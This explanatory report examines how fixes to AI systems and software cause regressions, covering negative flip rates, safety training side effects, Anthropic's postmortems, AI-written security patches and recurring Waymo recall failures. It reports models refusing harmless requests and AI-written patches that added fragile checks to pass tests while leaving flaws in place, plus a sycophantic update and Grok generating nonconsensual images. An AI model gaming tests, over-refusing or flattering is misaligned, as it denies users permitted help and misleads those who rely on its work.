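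The parts of a system also depend on each other's outputs, so improving one part can make the whole system worse. Suppose the speech recogniser is part of a reading program. It kept transcribing "barn" as "born" when children read aloud, so the programmers added a rule that changes "born" to "barn" in stories about farms. If another team then retrains the recogniser to transcribe both words correctly, the rule will start turning correct words into mistakes.

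In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up this problem as "changing anything changes everything". They applied it to a model's inputs, training settings and choice of data. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a later example, since it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

### Counting what an update breaks

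Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied the problem in image classifiers. They call a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong a *negative flip*. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all test cases that flip this way:

negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

Suppose the old version of a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 920. The average score has risen by two percentage points, but the individual cases might look like this:

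| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

The update fixed 70 cases and broke 50, a negative flip rate of 5%. If the new version's 80 mistakes had fallen at random, about 72 would have been on cases the old version got right. The new version therefore kept more of the old version's correct answers than chance would predict, but fewer than the two similar scores suggest.

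Some researchers divide the number of new failures by the number of cases the old version got right, which here gives 50/900, or 5.6%. That figure is more useful to a customer who wants to know how much of what used to work no longer does.

The rate doesn't show how much each flip matters. According to *ELODI* (2022), negative flips in image classifiers typically include both borderline cases and mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence. The 50 flips could also be spread over many subjects, or they could all concern late parcels, which would mean the update has introduced a new failure mode.

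### How often language models flip

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured how often updating small open models caused negative flips, where the new version gets something wrong that the old one got right. They trained an old and a new version of each model for the same task in the same way, then compared their answers. On multiple-choice and maths questions, the negative flip rate ranged from 2.0% to 11.6%. It tended to be highest when the two versions had similar scores. A much better new version makes fewer mistakes, so there are fewer that could be negative flips.

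These figures come from one answer per question, so some of the flips may be chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 questions ten times and counted only changes too large to be explained by ordinary variation. Llama 3.1 did reliably better than Llama 3 on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and the net gain was 1.6 points. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. Between two versions of Qwen, answers to 12.7% of questions seemed to get worse, but Cacioli found that randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many apparent declines.

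*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence on large commercial models. Xu and Wu put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels, almost no questions met these criteria.

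| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Cases that got worse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Everyday situations | +0.2 | 10.3% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Everyday situations | +8.3 | 3.1% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Academic knowledge | +1.6 | 10.3% | Cacioli |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Hard maths | +7.3 | 6.0% | Xu and Wu |
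| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 8.3% | Xu and Wu |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Academic knowledge | +1.4 | 4.4% | Xu and Wu |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 13.3% | Xu and Wu |

Xu and Wu made nine comparisons, and in every one some questions reliably improved while others reliably got worse. The average score rose in six of them, so a developer who looked only at the average would have accepted those six updates, even though 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions had got worse. These shares would probably be lower on easier tests, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change.

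GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but most of the drop came from formatting. When Xu and Wu rescored the same answers, ignoring certain differences in layout, the drop shrank to 0.04 points. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

Running each version only once would have been a poor way to detect these changes. Xu and Wu picked one answer from each version at random and looked for flips from right to wrong. They found 175 across the nine comparisons, but only 87 were on questions that had reliably got worse. Another 115 questions had reliably got worse but showed no such flip.

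Updating a model that developers use as a grader can also introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 at judging whether a document is relevant to a search, but got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that version 3.1 had got right. A team that updates its grader between the first test and the retest may therefore see changes that have nothing to do with its fix.

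All these figures come from general updates, which change far more than a fix for one failure usually does. They show that an average can improve despite many losses, but not how many losses a small fix causes.

### Over-refusal and forgetting

Safety training has two typical side effects. One is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. For example, if most of the training examples that mention poison end in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse questions about poisonous houseplants. The other is forgetting, in which the model loses skills or earlier fixes that the new examples don't cover.

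Safety fixes can make a model refuse harmless requests or follow instructions less well, and both effects can be large. Phi-3-small refused more than a quarter of the safe prompts in one benchmark, and A3 training lowered the instruction-following score of the model behind Safin-1.5 by about 20 points. But these losses aren't inevitable, since Qwen answered slightly more harmless requests after ReSI than before.

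Over-refusal matters because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model answers every request. A fix makes it refuse 90% of the harmful requests, but also 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, the fix prevents 90 harmful answers and causes 999 needless refusals. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but probably not if they concern swear words.

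A similar problem arises when developers teach a model to say that it doesn't know. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method for models that answer questions about images. The method doesn't change the model's answers and only adds the option to decline. Developers set the threshold for declining by measuring, on held-out images, how many correct answers the model would lose. A stricter limit on that loss preserves more correct answers, but the model also declines fewer of the questions it can't answer.

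Updates can also undo security fixes. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term *robustness negative flips* for cases where the old model resisted an attack and the new one doesn't. The offensive-message classifier had a mild form of this problem, scoring slightly lower on old attacks after its third round of training. A retest after any update, even one unrelated to security, should therefore include old attacks.

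### What the remedies cost

Mixing old examples into each new round of training, known as *replay*, limits forgetting but leaves less room for new examples. In ReSI, Zheng and colleagues divide the training data into new safety examples, replayed safety examples and general tasks such as maths problems. If a team has room for 10,000 examples and gives 30% each to replay and general tasks, 4,000 are left for the new failure. The team can train for longer instead, but that costs more.

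The replay set also grows with every fix, and some of it goes out of date. If the refund agent's company changes its policy, the old corrected conversations will teach the agent the wrong rules until somebody removes them.

Replaying refusals does not prevent over-refusal and may make it worse. To prevent it, developers need harmless examples that look like harmful ones. One method available to ReSI trains on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, with a suitable answer to each. Another uses reinforcement learning and gives no reward for refusing a harmless request, even though a refusal is safe. Both methods require someone to write or generate the harmless requests and check that they are harmless.

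Echterhoff and colleagues tried to prevent flips by training the new version of a model to imitate the old one on some predictions. As the new version learns a task, the training program checks each word or part of a word it predicts. If the prediction is wrong, the program pushes the new version towards the old version's prediction. Otherwise, the program keeps it close to a new version trained in the ordinary way.

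The method cut negative flips by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1%, for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 when tested on everyday situations. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, so part of the reduction came from the model making fewer mistakes overall. The method worked less well when one version was much better than the other, and it slightly increased flips on one test of Phi 2. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the new model could also inherit the old one's biases.

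A developer can also keep the old model and send it the cases that the new one is likely to get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for ways to recognise such cases. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was usually the best warning sign. On harder maths and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave the same answer was more often useful. No signal worked best everywhere, and the developer also has to pay to run two models.

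Regression suites can reveal side effects before release, though they don't prevent them. Their main drawback is the number of runs they require. Xu and Wu needed 135,000 answers to compare three models on 900 questions, and a company that releases a new version every week would have to repeat much of that work each time.

Random variation also makes it impractical to require a perfect score. If a suite has 1,000 tests and a good model passes each of them 99.9% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of passing them all in one run. Developers therefore set release gates that tolerate small losses, as ReSI's does. A loose gate lets some regressions through, while a strict one delays good fixes and leaves users with the original failure for longer. A sensible compromise is to be strict about tests for a few serious failures and allow some variation in the rest.

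### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Changes to the software and hardware that run a model can make its answers worse even if nobody has touched the weights. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had deteriorated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in its infrastructure:

- From 5 August, the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that it had set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the traffic made it far more common, and in the worst hour 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.
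- On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began to make very unlikely words probable. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or code with obvious errors.
- In late August, new code for choosing each next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The bug definitely affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and may have affected two other models.

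The compiler bug is a clear case of one fix causing another failure. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable words. Once the workaround was gone, the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were processing together. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which made the system slightly less efficient.

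Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and releases changes to a small group first, but these checks missed the problems. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty word may not change its final score. Another is that the misrouting was rare at first. If Anthropic had sent 1,000 test questions through the same system as customers' requests, only about eight would have gone to the wrong servers.

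The complaints were also hard to interpret. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the routine traffic change. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

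### Three well-meant changes to Claude Code

The three changes that harmed Claude Code in spring 2026 were all attempts to improve it. Some users had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. In testing, it had found slightly worse results but much shorter waits, which seemed a good trade-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

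The bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning probably also used up customers' usage allowances faster, because Claude Code could no longer reuse stored work. One change had therefore probably caused two sets of complaints that seemed unrelated.

Anthropic's tests had detected the downside of the lower reasoning setting, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The tests missed the other two problems, partly because an unrelated display change hid the lost reasoning in most sessions.

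InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in the analysis.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also tries to limit changes meant for one model to that model. The word limit on Claude's answers, for example, was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it also made Opus 4.6 worse.

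### How often do ordinary software fixes go wrong?

Programmers had this problem long before language models. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. They found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release were incorrect and had affected users. For bugs involving the timing of several processes running at once, 39% of fixes were incorrect. Incorrect fixes often came from programmers unfamiliar with the code, and 27% came from programmers who had never worked on the files concerned.

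Bad fixes can also form chains. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe cases where fixing one regression accidentally introduced the next.

If incorrect fixes occurred at the rates Yin and colleagues reported, and each added one new fault of the usual kind, the repair models would still predict a falling failure rate, but it would fall roughly 15–24% more slowly. No comparable figure exists for fixes to language models, and one would be hard to produce because a retrained model can get slightly worse at thousands of things without having any new fault that could be counted.

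### Security patches written by AI

AI models now write many software fixes themselves. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The company, which makes a password manager, had the models write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed security flaws in widely used software. It excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix. The others turned out as follows:

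| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and left everything else working as before | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some of the patches that wrongly changed a program's behaviour made it reject valid inputs along with malicious ones, a software version of over-refusal. Even when the models received only correct guidance, the share of clean fixes was 31%, compared with 15% when the guidance about the cause or the remedy was wrong.

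These figures are rough. flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) highlights weaknesses that the researchers themselves had reported. The same two models graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. For one Linux flaw, 248 patches contained a known bug, but the graders caught it in only 24. The true share of clean fixes may therefore be lower than 26%. However, the Linux maintainers' own first fix contained the same bug, and the experiment had no group of human programmers for comparison.

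The 53.9% also isn't directly comparable to Yin and colleagues' 15–24%, so the gap doesn't show that AI writes much worse fixes than people do. Yin and colleagues studied fixes that developers had already accepted and released. The 1Password patches were first drafts for unusually complicated flaws, and a careful team would have rejected many of them.

Passing a test was weak evidence that a patch had removed the cause of a vulnerability. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) describes models adding fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place. More than a third of the patches that counted as fixing the flaw had a similar weakness. In one program, for example, users' input could reach a component that couldn't handle it safely. The right fix was to replace that component with a restricted one, but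 both models often just escaped certain characters in the input, marking them to be treated as ordinary text. That may block the reported attack but still let a different input reach the unsafe component.

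## Do failures come back after a fix has been released to the public?

Some do, and the clearest examples involve driverless cars. When a company repairs a chatbot, outsiders seldom learn whether the same failure happened again. But US law requires companies to report vehicle safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports and can investigate whether a repair worked. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several recent reports. Its cars have passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, and both failures returned after the company released fixes.

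### Recalls and recall queries

In a *recall*, a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and repairs it free of charge. For a software defect, the repair is often an update sent over the internet. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it can update the whole fleet in about two weeks without contacting any customers. It sometimes finishes the repair before filing the recall.

After a recall, the manufacturer must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo. These reports mostly track how many vehicles have had the repair. This count is useful when customers may ignore a recall notice, but Waymo can quickly reach 100% whether or not the repair works.

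If NHTSA doubts that a repair worked, it can open a *recall query*, which can lead to a new or wider recall. Opening a query doesn't mean the agency has found the repair inadequate. NHTSA can also demand data during investigations. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it warned Waymo that failing to answer properly could cost up to $27,874 a day per violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

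### The update that sent cars past school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Other drivers must wait, often in both directions, because children may be crossing.

Waymo's software also has features that keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reports that these features began to cause trouble after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, this regression came from parts that had seemed harmless separately.

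Waymo released the new software widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring detected what Waymo later identified as the first known case: a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm went back in. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such incidents, and on 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The fix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over keeping out of other vehicles' way. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

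On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to file a recall after considering how often human drivers pass school buses. The filing, dated 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. It lists 12 traffic citations for passing school buses, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

Taken alone, the filing describes a successful repair. Waymo found the cause, fixed it on every car, and knew of no related citations after that.

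### Before and after 17 November

Austin's school district kept its own count using cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, listed 19 incidents since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

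It was too early to tell whether the fix had worked. Waymo had reassured the district before the fix was on every car, and it didn't finish updating them until 17 November. The letter gives no dates for the five incidents, so some or all of them may have involved cars with the old software.

Later incidents are better evidence. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin's total had reached 23 by late January 2026. At least three incidents happened well after 17 November. On 19 December, a car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, and two more incidents followed on 12 and 14 January.

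| Period | State of the fix | Incidents in Austin's count |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the school year to 5 November 2025 | Not yet released, or just starting | 14 |
| 5 to 20 November 2025 | Reached the last cars on 17 November | 5 |
| 20 November 2025 to late January 2026 | On every car | 4 more |

The fix did not eliminate the failure, but it may have made it rarer. The last period lasted about nine weeks. If schools were closed for three of them, the four incidents happened over six weeks of school. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, six weeks would have produced nine incidents on average, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about 5%. This is weak evidence that the fix helped, since the numbers are small and Waymo may have changed how much it drove near the buses.

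Some incidents probably had a different cause from the one Waymo fixed. Its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that cars had sometimes done so before the August release. The incident that led NHTSA to open its first investigation in October 2025 also looks different from the one Waymo described. A car came out of a side street, turned left across the front of a stopped bus and drove past its stop arm, close to children getting off.

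### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The 12 January incident had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a road with two through-lanes each way. The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars passed the bus on the far side of the road. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and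 the car behind followed it.

A retest of the November fix might well have missed this failure. In the earlier failure, which Waymo had repaired, the software drove on because it calculated that the car was in the bus's way. On 12 January the car stopped correctly and requested help, but a remote worker gave the wrong answer, with the same result for the children. The failure mode belongs to the whole system, including remote workers, and a team that fixes one cause can easily mistake that for fixing the failure mode.

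Fixing the new cause might involve training the remote workers, showing them better video, or keeping the car stopped until two people agree. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December to explain what remote workers do around school buses and how they or the software decide that a car may proceed.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

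The news site Bot Mutiny read NHTSA's filing for *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) and found that the agency had kept its total confidential. Public figures allow a rough guess at how many incidents came after the fix. At least 14 of Austin's incidents happened before Waymo finished it. If NHTSA counted all of those, and most of the incidents it counted came after the fix, then it counted at least 15 later ones, far more than the four that Austin had added by January.

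Even if most incidents came after the fix, the failure could have become less common. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's investigation continued for nearly a year afterwards. Suppose the agency counted 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in nine months of school after the fix. The monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to about 7.

Waymo's cars were also driving more. In October 2025 NHTSA said they were driving about two million miles a week. Their total passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and, according to Fortune, 270 million by June 2026, an average of over three million a week between those dates. If the cars in the example drove 50% more miles a month after the fix than before it, the rate per mile would have fallen by nearly 80%.

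The count of failures can also rise because people are watching more closely. Once NHTSA, school districts and reporters were looking for Waymo cars near school buses, they were more likely to notice one that failed to stop. NHTSA tried to limit this problem by asking Waymo for every complaint, citation and field report from the previous three years, but Waymo could supply only incidents it knew about. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded violations both before and after the fix, so increased attention is less likely to explain the later cases there.

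Miles aren't the best basis for comparison, since a car can drive all day without seeing a school bus. The most useful failure rate would be

failure rate = stopped school buses passed illegally / stopped school buses encountered

NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of school-bus encounters for each car. In public, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said only that its cars have "thousands" of these encounters a week. Three failures to stop in a week would be one in every 1,000 encounters if there were 3,000 encounters, but one in every 3,000 if there were 9,000. Without the number of encounters before and after the fix, outsiders can't tell how much the fix helped.

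The same problem affects Peña's claim that Waymo's cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that drivers in the United States break the rule 42 million times a year, but that is also a count, and the country has vastly more ordinary cars than robotaxis. A fair comparison would need the number of buses each group encountered, preferably on similar roads.

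Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. If later updates caused the improvement, the company may have solved the problem on a second or third attempt. But citations undercount failures. Waymo's own monitoring recorded the incident of 22 September 2025, but the company received no citation for it.

### Closed freeway lanes

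Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents in April and May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises a later filing and is the source for the autumn figures.

| Incidents in 2026 | Waymo's response |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April: six in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learned of and responded to closures |
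| 18 May: seven in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November: eight | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November: three | Stopped all freeway service and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

The first failures had different causes. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked off a lane, because the software either didn't recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

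The next incidents Rivers describes began three months later. The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the November recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days after the update, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

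California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway service nationwide. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

This is stronger evidence of recurrence than the school-bus case, because the dates leave little doubt that incidents followed each fix. The table can't give a failure rate, though, because it doesn't show how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly. The 24 incidents also aren't independent. Fifteen of them happened on three days. All of Waymo's cars run much the same software, so several cars that reach the same unusual roadworks can easily make the same mistake, while a group of human drivers is less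 likely to make an identical one on the same day.

In both the school-bus and Bay Area failures, the software followed one sensible rule when it should have followed a more important one. It got out of a bus's way instead of waiting, and it entered a construction zone to avoid other hazards. Waymo fixed each conflict by changing which rule took priority. Driving involves so many rules that fixing one conflict may leave many others. However, too little is public about the autumn incidents to tell whether they had a similar cause.

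### Keeping cars away from the problem

When Waymo had no reliable fix, it sometimes kept its cars out of the situations where they failed. It restricted freeway driving, for example, and took similar steps for floods. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. While the company worked on a permanent repair, it tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps. NHTSA reports that all the affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April 2026.

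Restrictions can prevent a failure from recurring even if nobody knows its cause. A car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, whether the fault lies in its cameras, its priorities or a remote worker's answer. But passengers lose part of the service, and the protection ends when the company lifts the restriction. Waymo lifted its freeway restrictions twice in 2026, and further incidents followed both times.

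Waymo rejected a similar restriction around school buses. Austin's school district had asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In an email on 24 November 2025, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service. If Waymo had accepted the restriction and kept it in place through 12 January, none of its cars would have been on the road to pass the bus at 7:55 that morning.

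That restriction would have covered more than eight hours a day, including most of the commute, to prevent an incident that had happened once or twice a week. Some passengers would have taken human-driven cars instead, which may be more dangerous.

### Fewer crashes, with the same mistake

Waymo's overall crash record is good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Rivers cites a Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

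These figures could hold even if a failure kept recurring. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18. If Waymo's cars caused one more by passing school buses, the total would be 19 and the reduction would still be 81%. So far Waymo has reported no collisions from the school-bus or closed-lane failures, so these failures haven't raised its crash rate, and a low rate is poor evidence that either fix worked.

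A car can also break a traffic rule and still be good at avoiding people. Waymo said in its school-bus filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working as its cars drove past the buses. This ability can make a crash less severe. In Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

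Quick braking reduces the harm, but it is a backup. Traffic laws make cars wait for school buses so that a child's safety doesn't depend on a driver's reactions. An average over all roads also may not reflect the risk to one group, since Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers for most road users and still add a risk for children getting on and off buses.

### Tesla's Autopilot and xAI's Grok

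In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because the controls in Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not do enough to keep drivers paying attention. The remedy was a software update with more warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and the results of its own early tests. It also noted that part of the remedy worked only if owners opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

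By May 2024 Tesla had reported 20 crashes involving updated cars. As with the school buses, we can't tell from this number whether the fix made crashes less common, because two million cars would probably have had some crashes even if the fix had helped a great deal. NHTSA's tests could be more informative, since testers can put cars with and without the update through the same situations. The public evidence on Waymo comes almost entirely from incidents on the road.

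Outsiders can easily retest a chatbot after a fix, as Reuters did with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, the social network X announced restrictions on what Grok would generate. Nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January, around the time of the announcement, and for 29 of 43 in late January.

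The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. Reuters couldn't tell what had caused the drop. The reporters' prompts were not typical of what users ask for, so neither percentage shows how often failures occur in ordinary use. But the restrictions were almost certainly inadequate when Reuters tested them, because two-thirds of the later tests still produced a failure. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests, so a much lower rate was possible.

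### Has any fix lasted?

Waymo's fix for cars hitting gates may have lasted. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. The recall applies to software released before 7 November 2024, and NHTSA investigated Waymo's cars from May 2024 to July 2025. None of the four later Waymo recalls described above concerns gates or chains, and a collision is more likely to leave a record than a car that passes a bus when nobody is watching. This is encouraging, but nobody has published how many gates Waymo's cars have encountered since the fix without hitting one.

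Waymo's newest repair is too recent to judge. On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall about police officers directing traffic by hand. In one case, a car obeyed an officer's directions, something briefly blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, so the fix had been in use for less than a month by the end of November.

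Public records probably make fixes look less durable than they are. A failure that returns can lead to complaints, news stories and a recall query, while a fix that works usually produces no further documents. Three documented recurrences can't show what share of fixes fail. To measure that, researchers would need to choose a set of fixes at release and follow each one for the same length of time.

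Companies could make lasting fixes easier to recognise by publishing how often their products meet the situation that used to cause the failure. If Waymo's cars had 3,000 school-bus encounters a week and made no mistakes for ten weeks, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 10,000. This assumes that somebody checks every encounter and that the encounters are reasonably independent. Waymo would also need to keep checking after unrelated software updates, because a change in how its cars predict other road users' behaviour first caused them to drive past the school buses.
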